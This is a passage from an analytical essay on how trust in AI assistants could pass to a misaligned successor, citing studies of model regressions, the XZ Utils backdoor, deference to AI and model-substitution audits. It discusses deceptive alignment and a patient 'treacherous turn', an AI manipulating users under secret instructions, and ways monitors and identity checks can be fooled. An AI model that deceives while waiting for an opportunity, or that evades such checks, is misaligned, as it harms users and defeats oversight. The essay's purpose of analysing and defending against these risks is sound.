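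Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything could expect to break even. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85 per cent. For some workers, it now made errors only on a subset of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without an update. For others, the updated Marvin was also 85 per cent accurate but made errors on new kinds of object. These workers did worse than with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

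Their performance settled after a while, partly because the game told them after every round whether the AI had been right. The woman with the assistant gets that kind of feedback on her payments but hardly ever on medical advice, so she might never find out that the assistant's weak points had changed.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this problem. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict repeat offending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions performed better in every case, but their compatibility scores, which measure the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a program predicting deaths, which got wrong 60 per cent of the cases its predecessor had got right. Developers can reduce these new errors by adding a penalty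 for them during training, and Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty lowered accuracy only slightly.

Large language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of freely available models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They use the term *negative flip* for a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one does not. An older version of the model Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and its successor chose the howler monkey. Asked for the income of a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, the successor gave the figure one gets by counting the classes for one weekday instead of five.

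Sheng and Lu selected these examples after seeing the results, but flips were not rare. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems each, and the new versions failed on between 10 and 17 of those. The models were fairly small and answered without an extended reasoning phase, so the rates may not hold for the leading assistants. Flips also occurred on questions where the old model had been confident, so a user who knew its weak spots still could not have predicted where the new one would fail.

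None of these errors involves bad aims. The definition of compatibility would also cover a betrayal, since a successor that steals where its predecessor paid honestly is wrong where the old model was right. But the definition covers every possible case, and developers can test only a sample. If a model misbehaves on one task in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no example. A misaligned successor could get a perfect score on such a sample and still act badly when a rare opportunity came. Compatibility also places no limits on the new model where the old one failed, which includes the tasks that only the successor can do.

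### Whether people notice that an update made things worse

Users might protect themselves by comparing the old system with the new one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 308 people online and kept 280 after excluding those who gave no useful feedback or failed an attention check.

The participants watched a computer agent move around a gridworld, a game board made of squares. The agent gained four points for a blue ball and two for a green one. It lost two points for a red ball, three for stepping into lava and a tenth of a point for every step. Participants first answered questions about the rules and played three practice games themselves.

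Each participant then went through five updates. In each, they watched the agent play and corrected the moves they disagreed with. The system then searched a set of agents trained in advance and selected the one that best matched all their corrections so far. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse.

The 69 people in the control group read a notice that the agent had changed, and the new version took over automatically. The other participants watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. The demonstration used the board on which they had given their corrections for 62 of them, a randomly chosen board for 76, and the board on which the two agents' scores differed most for 73.

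| Direction of the update | Where the researchers scored the agents | Correct choices after seeing the original board | Correct choices after seeing the board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Original board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Worse | Average of 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

The second row, where the new agent was worse overall, matters most for succession. People who had watched both versions on the familiar board chose correctly in only 42.0 per cent of cases, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The percentages are shares of choices, not of people, since each person made several. The difference between the two groups would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.0002).

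The 42 per cent may reflect sound judgment based on unrepresentative evidence, so it would be too harsh to call it blind faith in updates. An updated agent can improve on one board and get worse on most others, and a person who has seen only that board has good reason to keep it. In the control group, updates improved the agent on the original board in 74 per cent of cases but across all boards in only 65 per cent. At least 9 per cent of the updates must therefore have helped on the original board but not overall, which is about a quarter of all the updates that did not help overall.

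Someone whose assistant has just changed is in the same position. She tests the new model, if at all, on her usual tasks, and she keeps it if it drafts her emails well. She will not think to test it on the unusual task where the two models differ.

People also didn't notice when they were poorly informed. Those who saw the original board were worse at rejecting harmful updates than those who saw the largest difference, yet they were about as satisfied with the demonstrations and gave them higher marks for showing the effect of their corrections.

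At the end, participants could play a round for a cash bonus themselves or let the agent play it. People who had been shown the largest difference also delegated more often than those who had seen random boards. They were the only group in which people who delegated had clearly better agents than people who did not, so their trust matched the agent's quality to some extent.

The experiment is better evidence about honest mistakes than about misaligned AI. To find the most revealing board, Solomon and colleagues needed to know every agent's score on each one. A developer who knew where a misaligned successor would differ most from its predecessor would already have discovered the misalignment. Participants had only about 25 minutes with an agent they rated, on average, as less skilled than themselves. People who have relied on an assistant for two years might scrutinise its replacement less,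 or might notice more differences because they know the old assistant so well.

### XZ Utils: a trusted name with a new maintainer

In the closest real precedent, a person took over a trusted position with its holder's approval. XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many Linux systems depend on it. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it since 2009. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending in improvements.

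*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) uses the project's code, emails and public activity logs to reconstruct what happened next. Jia Tan reviewed other people's code reasonably well. In May and June 2022, other accounts, probably invented for the purpose, pressed Collin to bring in more maintainers. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports his reply that the project was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan would "have a bigger role in the future". By the end of 2022, Jia Tan was publishing the project's releases and had set up its new home on GitHub, which gave him ownership of it there.

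Over the next year he took over most of the routine work. Much of it was documentation and translation, which earned him credit without attracting much scrutiny. In early 2024 he hid a back door in the software that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in. He put part of the malicious code in files that looked like ordinary test data, and added another part only to the packages that Linux distributors download, not to the public source code.

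Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits, the recorded changes to the project's code, and found malicious code in eight. A random sample of 50 would have had roughly a two in three chance of including none of the eight. Even someone who read the full history up to the end of 2023 would have seen a helpful colleague with, at most, a few odd habits.

Jia Tan's new position also led people who had never dealt with him to trust him. Google's free service OSS-Fuzz feeds unusual inputs to important programs to expose errors. In 2023 Jia Tan asked Google to switch off one kind of test for XZ Utils, and this change later helped to conceal the back door. According to Lins and colleagues, an automated check labelled his request "ready to merge" because he had contributed to the project and was one of its listed contacts, a role he had gained a few months earlier with Collin's approval. The check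 worked as Google intended, since it only verified that the request came from a maintainer of XZ Utils.

The back door reached test versions of some Linux systems in the spring of 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were using an unusual amount of processing power, investigated, and found the back door on 28 March. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone exploited it, and they attribute the discovery partly to luck. Afterwards Collin had to review almost three years of Jia Tan's work.

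The XZ Utils case resembles an AI succession in one respect. Distributors trusted the name because of Collin's work, and they kept accepting releases after Collin let someone else make them. But Jia Tan spent more than two years earning Collin's trust, whereas a new AI model can receive a trusted name and all its users on the day it is released. A large AI company can also test a new model far more thoroughly than an overworked volunteer could investigate a stranger on the internet.

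### Misaligned while earning trust

Jia Tan inherited the trust that Collin had earned for XZ Utils, and he also earned trust of his own while apparently planning to abuse it. An AI could earn trust this way without inheriting any. The woman's assistant, for example, might have been the same misaligned model since the day she installed it.

Writers on AI safety call a system *deceptively aligned* if it behaves well to keep its developers from retraining it or shutting it down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *treacherous turn* for the moment when such a system stops cooperating because it has become strong enough to succeed without doing so.

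A system can also change without anyone replacing it. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, an AI with largely benign motivations at release can develop dangerous ones while in use. People's initially justified trust in it would then be misplaced, even though its name, model and record stayed the same.

| Case | Which system earned the trust | Whether that system deserved it |
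|---|---|---|
| Succession by a misaligned model | The previous model | Yes, if it was benign |
| Treacherous turn | The misaligned system itself | No |
| Misalignment that develops in use | The same system, before it changed | Yes, until it changed |

Two years of good service seem to be strong evidence against a treacherous turn, but they may be no evidence at all. Bayes' rule shows why. It states how a belief should change in response to evidence. Let D be the hypothesis that the assistant is a patient deceiver, B the hypothesis that it is benign, and R its spotless record. Then

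P(D given R) = P(R given D) × P(D) / [P(R given D) × P(D) + P(R given B) × P(B)].

Suppose the woman starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that her assistant is a patient deceiver. Suppose also that a benign assistant would certainly produce a spotless record, and that a patient deceiver would too, because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Both likelihoods are then 1, so her suspicion after seeing a spotless record is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), which is still 5 per cent, and another ten years of good service would not change it.

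The conclusion depends on how long a misaligned assistant would wait before misbehaving. If it had a 10 per cent chance of visibly misbehaving each month, it would have only about an 8 per cent chance of getting through two years without doing so. The same clean record would then reduce her suspicion from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

| If the assistant is misaligned, it is ... | Suspicion at the start | Suspicion after a spotless two years |
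|---|---|---|
| Always impatient | 5% | 0.4% |
| Equally likely to be patient or impatient | 5% | 2.8% |
| Always patient | 5% | 5% |
| Always patient, and less prone to honest mistakes than a benign AI | 5% | 5.5% |

The second row is probably the most realistic. The record is useful because it nearly rules out an impatient misaligned AI. But it doesn't help rule out a patient one, which makes up more than nine tenths of the remaining risk. In the last row, a benign assistant has a 10 per cent chance of spoiling its record with an honest mistake, so a spotless record is slight evidence against the assistant being benign.

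The 5 per cent probability of a patient deceiver is only an illustration, because Bayes' rule does not supply a starting probability. Two good years are no reason for anyone to change their mind about patient deceivers, whether they fear them or think them almost impossible. That would take a different kind of evidence, such as how the assistant behaves when it believes nobody is watching, or what researchers can learn from its internal workings.

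The same arithmetic applies to a successor. In addition, even a record that ruled out misalignment in the old model would not rule it out in the new one. A patient, deceptive model that takes over a trusted name does not have to earn trust first, and it can add years of good service of its own before it acts.

### When users or developers reject a successor

Users sometimes object when a model is replaced. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which many people had been using, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and some said that the new model was colder and that they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. These users had become attached to GPT-4o and could tell it from its replacement, so they did not simply transfer their trust to whatever model OpenAI offered under the name ChatGPT.

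The protest is good evidence that some people notice a change of model, but not that they would notice a change in the model's aims. The protesters mainly wanted GPT-4o's manner back, which a developer can reproduce and a misaligned model could imitate. Their preference was also not a reliable guide to which model served them better. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users might not have resisted a successor that pleased them more than GPT-4o did.

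We also don't know how common the reaction was, because people who were content with GPT-5, or who never noticed the change, had no reason to write about it. The protest only delayed the replacement, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users can refuse a new model permanently only if the company keeps the old one running or if they are willing to leave, which means giving up an assistant that already knows their affairs.

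A developer can stop a successor before it inherits anything. Suppose a company's internal tests show a new model acting beyond its authorised scope. An assistant with that fault might do things with a user's mailbox or bank account that she never agreed to. If the company shelves the release, the model never gets its predecessor's users and permissions.

This is a stronger objection to the claim that succession is dangerous than the protests over GPT-4o, because it does not depend on users noticing anything. It does depend on the company being willing to give up a planned product despite commercial pressure to release it, and on tests that can reveal the fault. A model that overstepped its authority only after release, when it had access to real accounts, could pass the same tests and replace its predecessor on schedule.

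## Deference to AI in general, and how distrust spreads

On the travel site, the woman with the assistant uses an AI that has its own name and web address and no access to her accounts. It isn't impersonating another system, it hasn't hijacked a channel, and no company has transferred another system's users to it. If she takes its advice because AI has served her well before, it benefits from general deference.

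A misaligned AI could use its own name and still exploit a person's general deference to AI. Proof of identity would not protect her, because the AI could truthfully show who made it. The company behind her usual assistant could not protect her by guarding its name and servers, because the misaligned AI would use neither.

General deference to AI is only the extra weight a person gives advice because an AI gave it, and other kinds of trust are easy to mistake for it. Suppose a traveller books the hotel that a travel site's AI recommends. If she does so because a friend praised the site, she is trusting the friend. If she does so because she recognises the company behind it, she is trusting a brand. If the AI gave her good reasons, it persuaded her, and a human travel agent with the same reasons might have done so too. She may not know which of these influenced her, so researchers have to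 vary them one at a time.

Good service from one AI might make people more willing to accept another, and betrayal might make them less willing. In the earlier acceptance-rate model, these changes would raise or lower aU, the acceptance rate of an unknown AI. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive good, bad or no service from one AI, then measure how often they accept advice from a different one. Three studies from 2026 come close. Two follow people's trust in a single AI over one session, and the third asks people about AI assistants in general after one has manipulated them.

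### An AI with no record

The claim that benign AI helps a later misaligned AI assumes that people would otherwise be wary of the later one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found little such wariness in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*.

In each of their four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

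| Adviser's record over four conversations | Gave way, if told the right answer after each conversation | Gave way, if never told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The middle column comes from an experiment with 123 students, and the last column from a later one with 128. When people got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times persuaded them about as often as one that had always been right.

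Participants felt unsure about the fifth question in these experiments, so they had little reason to resist the advice. A third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the adviser succeeded in 38 per cent of cases after a perfect record and in 48 per cent after an all-wrong record, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 67 and 21 per cent. A perfect record therefore helped the adviser much more when participants could confirm it. The woman gets that kind of confirmation from her payments but mostly not from her medical questions.

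Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In their fourth experiment, 263 adults received advice from either an AI or another participant, with feedback. When they disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, AI advisers prevailed 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 50 per cent. After four right answers in a row, the AI prevailed 90 per cent of the time, which was not a statistically significant increase.

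That comparison probably understates the effect of a good record, because advisers argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong, a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 74 to 90 per cent, and a mixed record lowered it to 55 per cent. The rise to 90 per cent comes from an exploratory analysis, and a version that used more of the data gave a weaker result.

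If these figures are roughly right, impersonation helps an AI less than in the acceptance-rate model's invented example. There, passing for the trusted assistant raised an AI's acceptance rate 35 percentage points above a stranger's, whereas here the gain would be 16 points. A stranger also did better than an adviser with a mixed record, so an AI that people had caught in errors could gain by returning under a new name, unless their distrust extended to other AIs. An experiment would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 74 to 64 per cent in the acceptance of a second AI, but the groups in the fourth experiment had between 53 and 77.

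### Where the high starting trust comes from

Jones and colleagues show that people can defer to an AI that has no track record of its own, but not that they would do so if AI in general had none. Their participants had never met this adviser, but most had presumably used other chatbots, and good experience with those may be why they listened. In that case, the high starting point is deference to AI in general, and four more conversations could add little to what participants had built up over years of using other systems.

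The results fit other explanations equally well. People may defer to any fluent adviser that researchers supply. The participants also had little to lose by deferring, since nobody paid them for right answers. Testing people who have never used an AI would help separate these explanations, but such people are becoming hard to find.

The fourth experiment helps to separate deference to AI from the effect of what the AI said. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or a machine, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. If people deferred to AI as such, those who believed they were talking to an AI should have given way more often than those who believed they were talking to a person. The two groups gave way at nearly the same rate, 51 and 47 per cent, although with only 123 people the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

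The other detail suggests some deference. In the third experiment, half the participants had no conversation and saw only one line, attributed to "the LLM Assistant", that named an answer without giving a reason. Among those who received no feedback, between 16 and 19 per cent abandoned an answer they had been sure of, whereas the researchers estimated that about 3 per cent would have done so by chance. An unexplained answer attributed to an AI therefore had some influence, and a conversation had at least twice as much. But nobody saw the same line attributed to a person or a textbook, so people may give some weight to any hint.

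Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied people whose prior trust in AI varied. They showed 205 participants 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation, and asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 7. Ten of the answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written plausible explanations for them.

Participants with strong initial trust in AI rated wrong answers 4.61 on average, higher than any other group did, and Fan and colleagues count them among the most vulnerable. But they rated right answers 5.78, and this gap of 1.17 points was also the largest of any group. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the sceptics did, but were still the most exposed because they rated both kinds higher. Since the researchers measured initial trust rather than creating it, we can't tell from this result whether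 that trust came from good service or from temperament.

### How far distrust travels

Fan and colleagues found almost no sign that one bad answer made people suspicious of the next, even within a session. Participants rated a right answer 0.37 points higher than a wrong one, on average, but whether the *previous* answer had been right changed the rating by only 0.01. The average rating drifted down from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the whole sequence.

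Fan and colleagues also report a much steeper fall, from 4.1 after one "detected" wrong answer to nearly 2.0 after ten in a row. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they counted a wrong answer as detected whenever the participant rated it 3 or lower. Long runs of detections therefore come from people who gave low ratings to almost everything, and who would probably have rated the next answer low anyway.

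Most participants' general opinion of AI also stayed the same after a session in which three quarters of the AI's answers were wrong. About 10 per cent moved from "somewhat trust" to neutral, and about 11 per cent moved the other way. The procedure includes no step that told participants which answers were wrong. Together with the no-feedback results of Jones and colleagues, this suggests that errors people cannot confirm do little harm to their trust in the system that made them, let alone in other systems.

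People may draw the wrong conclusion even from a confirmed error. In the first experiment, the adviser had instructions to mislead the students. After feedback had shown that it was wrong four times in a row, they thought it about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 on a seven-point scale) as to have had such instructions (5.9). Someone who thinks an AI made a mistake has reason to avoid that product, or to avoid asking AI about that subject, whereas thinking it was working against her would give her reason to doubt the motives behind other AIs too.

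Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, studied people who did learn about the motive. In their study, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic they chose. The AI had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, for example by nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. 250 participants talked to the AI unaided, while the other 238 used an interface called DISARM, which began to label manipulative replies after the AI's third message and named the hidden aim that each might serve. Participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without the labels, and 3.3 points with them.

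The researchers then told all the participants that the AI had been manipulating them and explained its goal. Participants then re-rated four statements about AI assistants in general that they had rated before the conversation. The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Statement about AI assistants in general | Without labels, before and after | With labels, before and after |
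|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 and 5.04 | 5.22 and 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 and 4.54 | 4.61 and 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 and 4.52 | 4.83 and 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 and 2.99 | 3.47 and 3.07 |

All the declines were statistically significant except the one from 4.60 to 4.54. Smith and colleagues attribute them to exposure to a manipulative agent, but the design cannot establish this. Every participant met the agent and heard the explanation before answering again, and no comparison group met a harmless one. The explanation alone might have lowered the ratings, as a newspaper report might. People who have just heard that an AI deceived them may also feel expected to rate AI lower.

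The comparison between the two groups is sounder because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points among people who saw the labels as the manipulation happened, but by only 0.06 among those who learned of it afterwards. The declines on the other three statements did not differ reliably between the groups.

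Even among people who saw the labels, most of the distrust was directed at the AI that caused it. Before the researchers explained anything, these people rated that AI's good intentions 1.5 points lower than the other group did. Their belief in the good motives of AI assistants in general fell by about 0.4 points more than the other group's. These figures suggest that about a quarter of the distrust spread to AI assistants in general, but the comparison is rough because the two questions used different wording and came at different times. The researchers asked within the same half-hour session, so they could not see how long the distrust lasted. They also did not test whether participants would refuse a request from the next AI they used.

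### What people say about AI and what they do

People often use AI in ways that do not match what they say about it. Of the 488 people in Smith and colleagues' sample, 83 per cent used AI at least once a week, and only three had never used it. About 81 per cent agreed that AI assistants give useful advice, and 55 per cent agreed that they have users' best interests in mind. Only 31 per cent said they would be comfortable acting on an assistant's advice without double-checking it. The participants had signed up to ask an AI for advice, so the general public probably uses AI less and may trust it less.

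They may not actually double-check, however. In the first experiment of Jones and colleagues, 61 per cent of the students who had learned that their adviser was always wrong adopted its answer. Asked just afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, this group gave it 2.5 out of 7. Several of Lit and colleagues' participants also carried out security advice they distrusted. After Smith and colleagues revealed the AI's harmful aim, the participants who had not seen labels still averaged 3.63 out of 7, down from 4.24, when asked whether they planned to act on at least some of its advice. Some of that advice may have been sound, but these participants had no easy way to tell which parts.

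A survey that found falling trust in AI would therefore be weak evidence that people had become harder to exploit. A user can lose much of her trust without revoking an assistant's access to her accounts, lowering its spending limit or going back to reading its reports. A rise in the number of users who take any of these steps would be better evidence.

### Persuasion without trust

A misaligned AI may not need people's trust, whether inherited or general, if it can talk them into what it wants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for this objection. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations, in four experiments with 6,923 people.

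In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had helped choose the topics and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

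Jones and colleagues point out that research on AI persuasion mostly uses anonymous systems in short, isolated encounters, so the AI persuades people without any record of good service. The objection therefore seems largely right for opinions and one-off decisions. An AI could probably change how people vote, or get a single payment out of them, without any established trust.

But changing someone's mind does not give an AI access to anything. The travel site's AI may convince the woman within 14 minutes that a hotel is excellent, but it still cannot pay for the room from her account or read her mailbox. Her own assistant can do both without saying anything to her. Persuasion works on decisions a person is about to make, and she has already settled many of the routine ones by giving her assistant standing permissions.

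The persuasive stranger would have to ask her for the same permissions, and she could refuse or mention the request to somebody else. It might still persuade her, since the donations suggest that people will do more than change their opinions. But if it needs six separate approvals and has an 80 per cent chance of getting each, it gets all six only about a quarter of the time, whereas a misaligned successor to her assistant would have all six from its first day.

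An AI may also lose much of its persuasive advantage when it has to write short messages. In the first experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages. Its lead over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, though the debaters had also received about eight hours of extra coaching by then. Many requests for permission are only a line long, and who appears to have sent them may matter more than the argument they make. Still, the restricted AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

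Trust can also add to the effect of persuasion, so even a very persuasive AI would gain from a good record. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the same language model succeeded 90 per cent of the time after a perfect record and 55 per cent after a mixed one.

The woman's trust in her own assistant might also protect her from a persuasive stranger. If she asks the assistant about the travel site's offer before accepting it, the stranger has to out-argue another AI that she already trusts and that may be equally persuasive. This protection depends on her assistant still being benign.

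### When one betrayal is enough

Distrust can protect people only from what happens after they become distrustful. Suppose one misaligned model runs the assistants of a million people. If it robs a thousand people a day and the press reports the thefts on the third day, nearly all the others still have time to cut off its access. But if it robs everyone in a single night, they have no reason to distrust it until the next morning.

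People would be better prepared for a misaligned AI if a different AI had already betrayed them in a smaller way. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into real organisations might serve as such a warning. But the measured spread of distrust from one AI to others is small, and slightly more wariness would hardly hinder an AI that can approach many people and needs only one to agree.

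Knowing the subject seems to help more than a general attitude does. In the study by Fan and colleagues, participants who said they had relied on their own knowledge rated right answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. Those who relied on the AI's explanation rated them 4.59 and 4.53, so they could hardly tell them apart. In biology and medicine, participants overall trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones (5.10 versus 4.76).

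Specific and timely warnings also did far more than general distrust. The labels in the DISARM study cut the manipulative AI's influence by 78 per cent, but they worked because the AI recorded its planned tactic and hidden aim before each reply and the interface displayed that record. When Smith and colleagues asked another language model to detect the tactics from the conversation alone, its judgements hardly agreed with those of human readers. A misaligned AI would have good reason not to record its plans honestly.

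Someone who distrusts AI in general also distrusts the AI systems that deserve trust. Suppose the travel site's payment page is fraudulent and the woman's assistant warns her. If she no longer believes any AI, she may ignore the warning and pay.

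## What would tie trust to the system that earned it

Trust would be less useful to a later misaligned AI if it stayed attached to the assistant that earned it. Several defences try to keep it attached, but each blocks only some of the four routes.

| Defence | Impersonation | Hijacked channel | Succession | General deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed software and verified addresses | Strong, if something enforces them | Weak | None | None |
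| Checks on which model is running | Expose some substitutes | Expose a swapped model | None | None |
| Notice of a new model, and fresh evaluation | None | None | Partial | None |
| Permissions that lapse | None | Limit the damage | Partial | None |
| Warnings, and training against manipulation | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

### Proof of origin

Companies authenticate software with digital signatures. The developer computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the program, and signs it with a secret key. The woman's new phone can check the signature with a matching public key and block any program that fails. This is a strong defence against a fake app because it works even if she never looks closely at the icon. But it protects her only if her phone requires a valid signature, and only for the program that carries it, as the Yoba downloads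 showed. A verified web address has a similar weakness, because anyone who registers a lookalike address can get a valid security certificate for it.

Authentication helps against hijacking mainly before a thief controls the account. For example, a physical security key will not work on a lookalike site, so a criminal gains little by luring an employee there. Authentication also does not stop a misaligned successor that is authorised, because it proves where a model came from, not what it aims to do.

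Even proof of origin is hard to give for an AI agent, because "the agent" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the model, the agent (a model set up with particular instructions and tools) and the workload (one running copy). It places most weaknesses at the agent level, where an attacker can insert instructions or steal login details without touching the model. Developers often publish a *model card*, which describes a model's training and test results, but the card doesn't prove that the model it describes is the one answering.

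Standards for agents are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little human supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft proposes a project and imposes no rules. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk on the next steps, reports more than 600 formal responses.

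The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without evidence of how safely it behaves, and that an agent should need a safety certificate before it may act in sensitive settings. The certificate would have to be issued for one version of a model, because a successor would inherit a certificate issued for the product's name.

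### Checking which model is running

A user who trusts a particular model might want proof that it is the one answering her. The audit of shadow APIs tried to establish this from outside by fingerprinting, and other researchers have tested the limits of such methods. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) considered a provider that advertises one model but secretly runs a cheaper one, perhaps for only some requests.

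Asking a model its name is the simplest check and the easiest to defeat. When Cai and colleagues told three other models, in a hidden instruction, that they were Meta's LLaMA, far fewer of the answers revealed the model's real identity. Programs that recognise a model by its writing style do better at telling unrelated models apart, with about 98 per cent accuracy in earlier research. But they were right only about 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, when they had to tell a model from a *quantised* copy of itself, which stores its numbers less precisely to save money.

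Statistical tests can compare a large batch of answers with answers from a genuine copy of the model, but these also failed when the provider sent only some requests to a substitute. When a quantised copy answered 20 per cent of the requests, the test flagged a substitution no more often than it would have by chance. Standard benchmarks are no more reliable, because a provider can recognise well-known questions and send them to the genuine model.

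Log-probabilities give a stronger signal. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An auditor who has the genuine model can run it on the same text and compare the logarithms of these probabilities with the provider's. If the provider is running the same model, the two sets should match except for small differences caused by hardware and software. This works only if the provider discloses its log-probabilities, and four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 disclosed none.

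The most robust method in the paper uses a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a chip that can prove which program and model are running inside it. In a test with a small Llama model, sealing the model cut total output by less than 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15 per cent with one. The main obstacle is that providers must choose to offer the proof. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone must publish the hash of the genuine model for comparison.

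Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, have since improved what an auditor can learn from text alone. Their difficulty was that honest providers run the same model with different settings. One important setting is the *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. The method scores each answer by how surprising the advertised model would find it:

z = S / √V.

S is the answer's total surprise minus the amount expected from the advertised model, and V is the variance of that surprise. The auditor finds the single temperature that centres the whole batch's scores on zero. This corrects for most of the harmless differences. She then counts the answers with z above 3. Honest providers produce a few of these, so she raises the alarm only if the count exceeds a threshold, which was between five and eight in 200 answers in the main tests.

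Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest services that ran two freely available models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each service. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, 200 requests exposed it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older statistical tests, set to allow for the same honest variation, never detected the main substitutes at that rate. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took at most eight minutes of computing. But the researchers created these mixtures themselves and did not catch any real provider cheating.

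The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting the method detected it at most 7 per cent of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of 400 answers. Succession also involves two closely related models, so a company that silently moved some users to a new version might escape notice. A very rare substitution is also hard to detect, because a sample of 200 requests may contain none of the substitute's answers.

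### Who could run the checks

The woman with the assistant can't run most of these checks, because her app gives her only text and she has no copy of the model to compare it with. Mei and colleagues' method requires the advertised model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. An independent auditor could check services that run freely available models, but would need cooperation from the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, which keep the weights of their leading models secret.

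Developers are best placed to run the checks. A developer can audit resellers that use its name, and on its own servers it can compare the hash of the running model's weights with the hash it approved. This would have exposed the swap in Lit and colleagues' chatbot experiment at once, because retraining changes the weights. The comparison is less reassuring if the intruder is an AI that maintains those servers, since it might be able to alter the check too. Sealed hardware, with an outside party holding the approved hash, would make that harder.

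None of this catches a hijacker who changes the model's instructions but not the model itself, though text audits may sometimes do so. One provider in Mei and colleagues' sample openly added its own instructions to every request, and the method flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. But flagging an assistant app this way would be weak evidence of hijacking, because nearly every such app adds instructions for legitimate reasons.

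A successor passes all these checks. When the company replaces the model, it approves a new hash, and the sealed chip correctly proves that the new model is running.

### When the company changes the model

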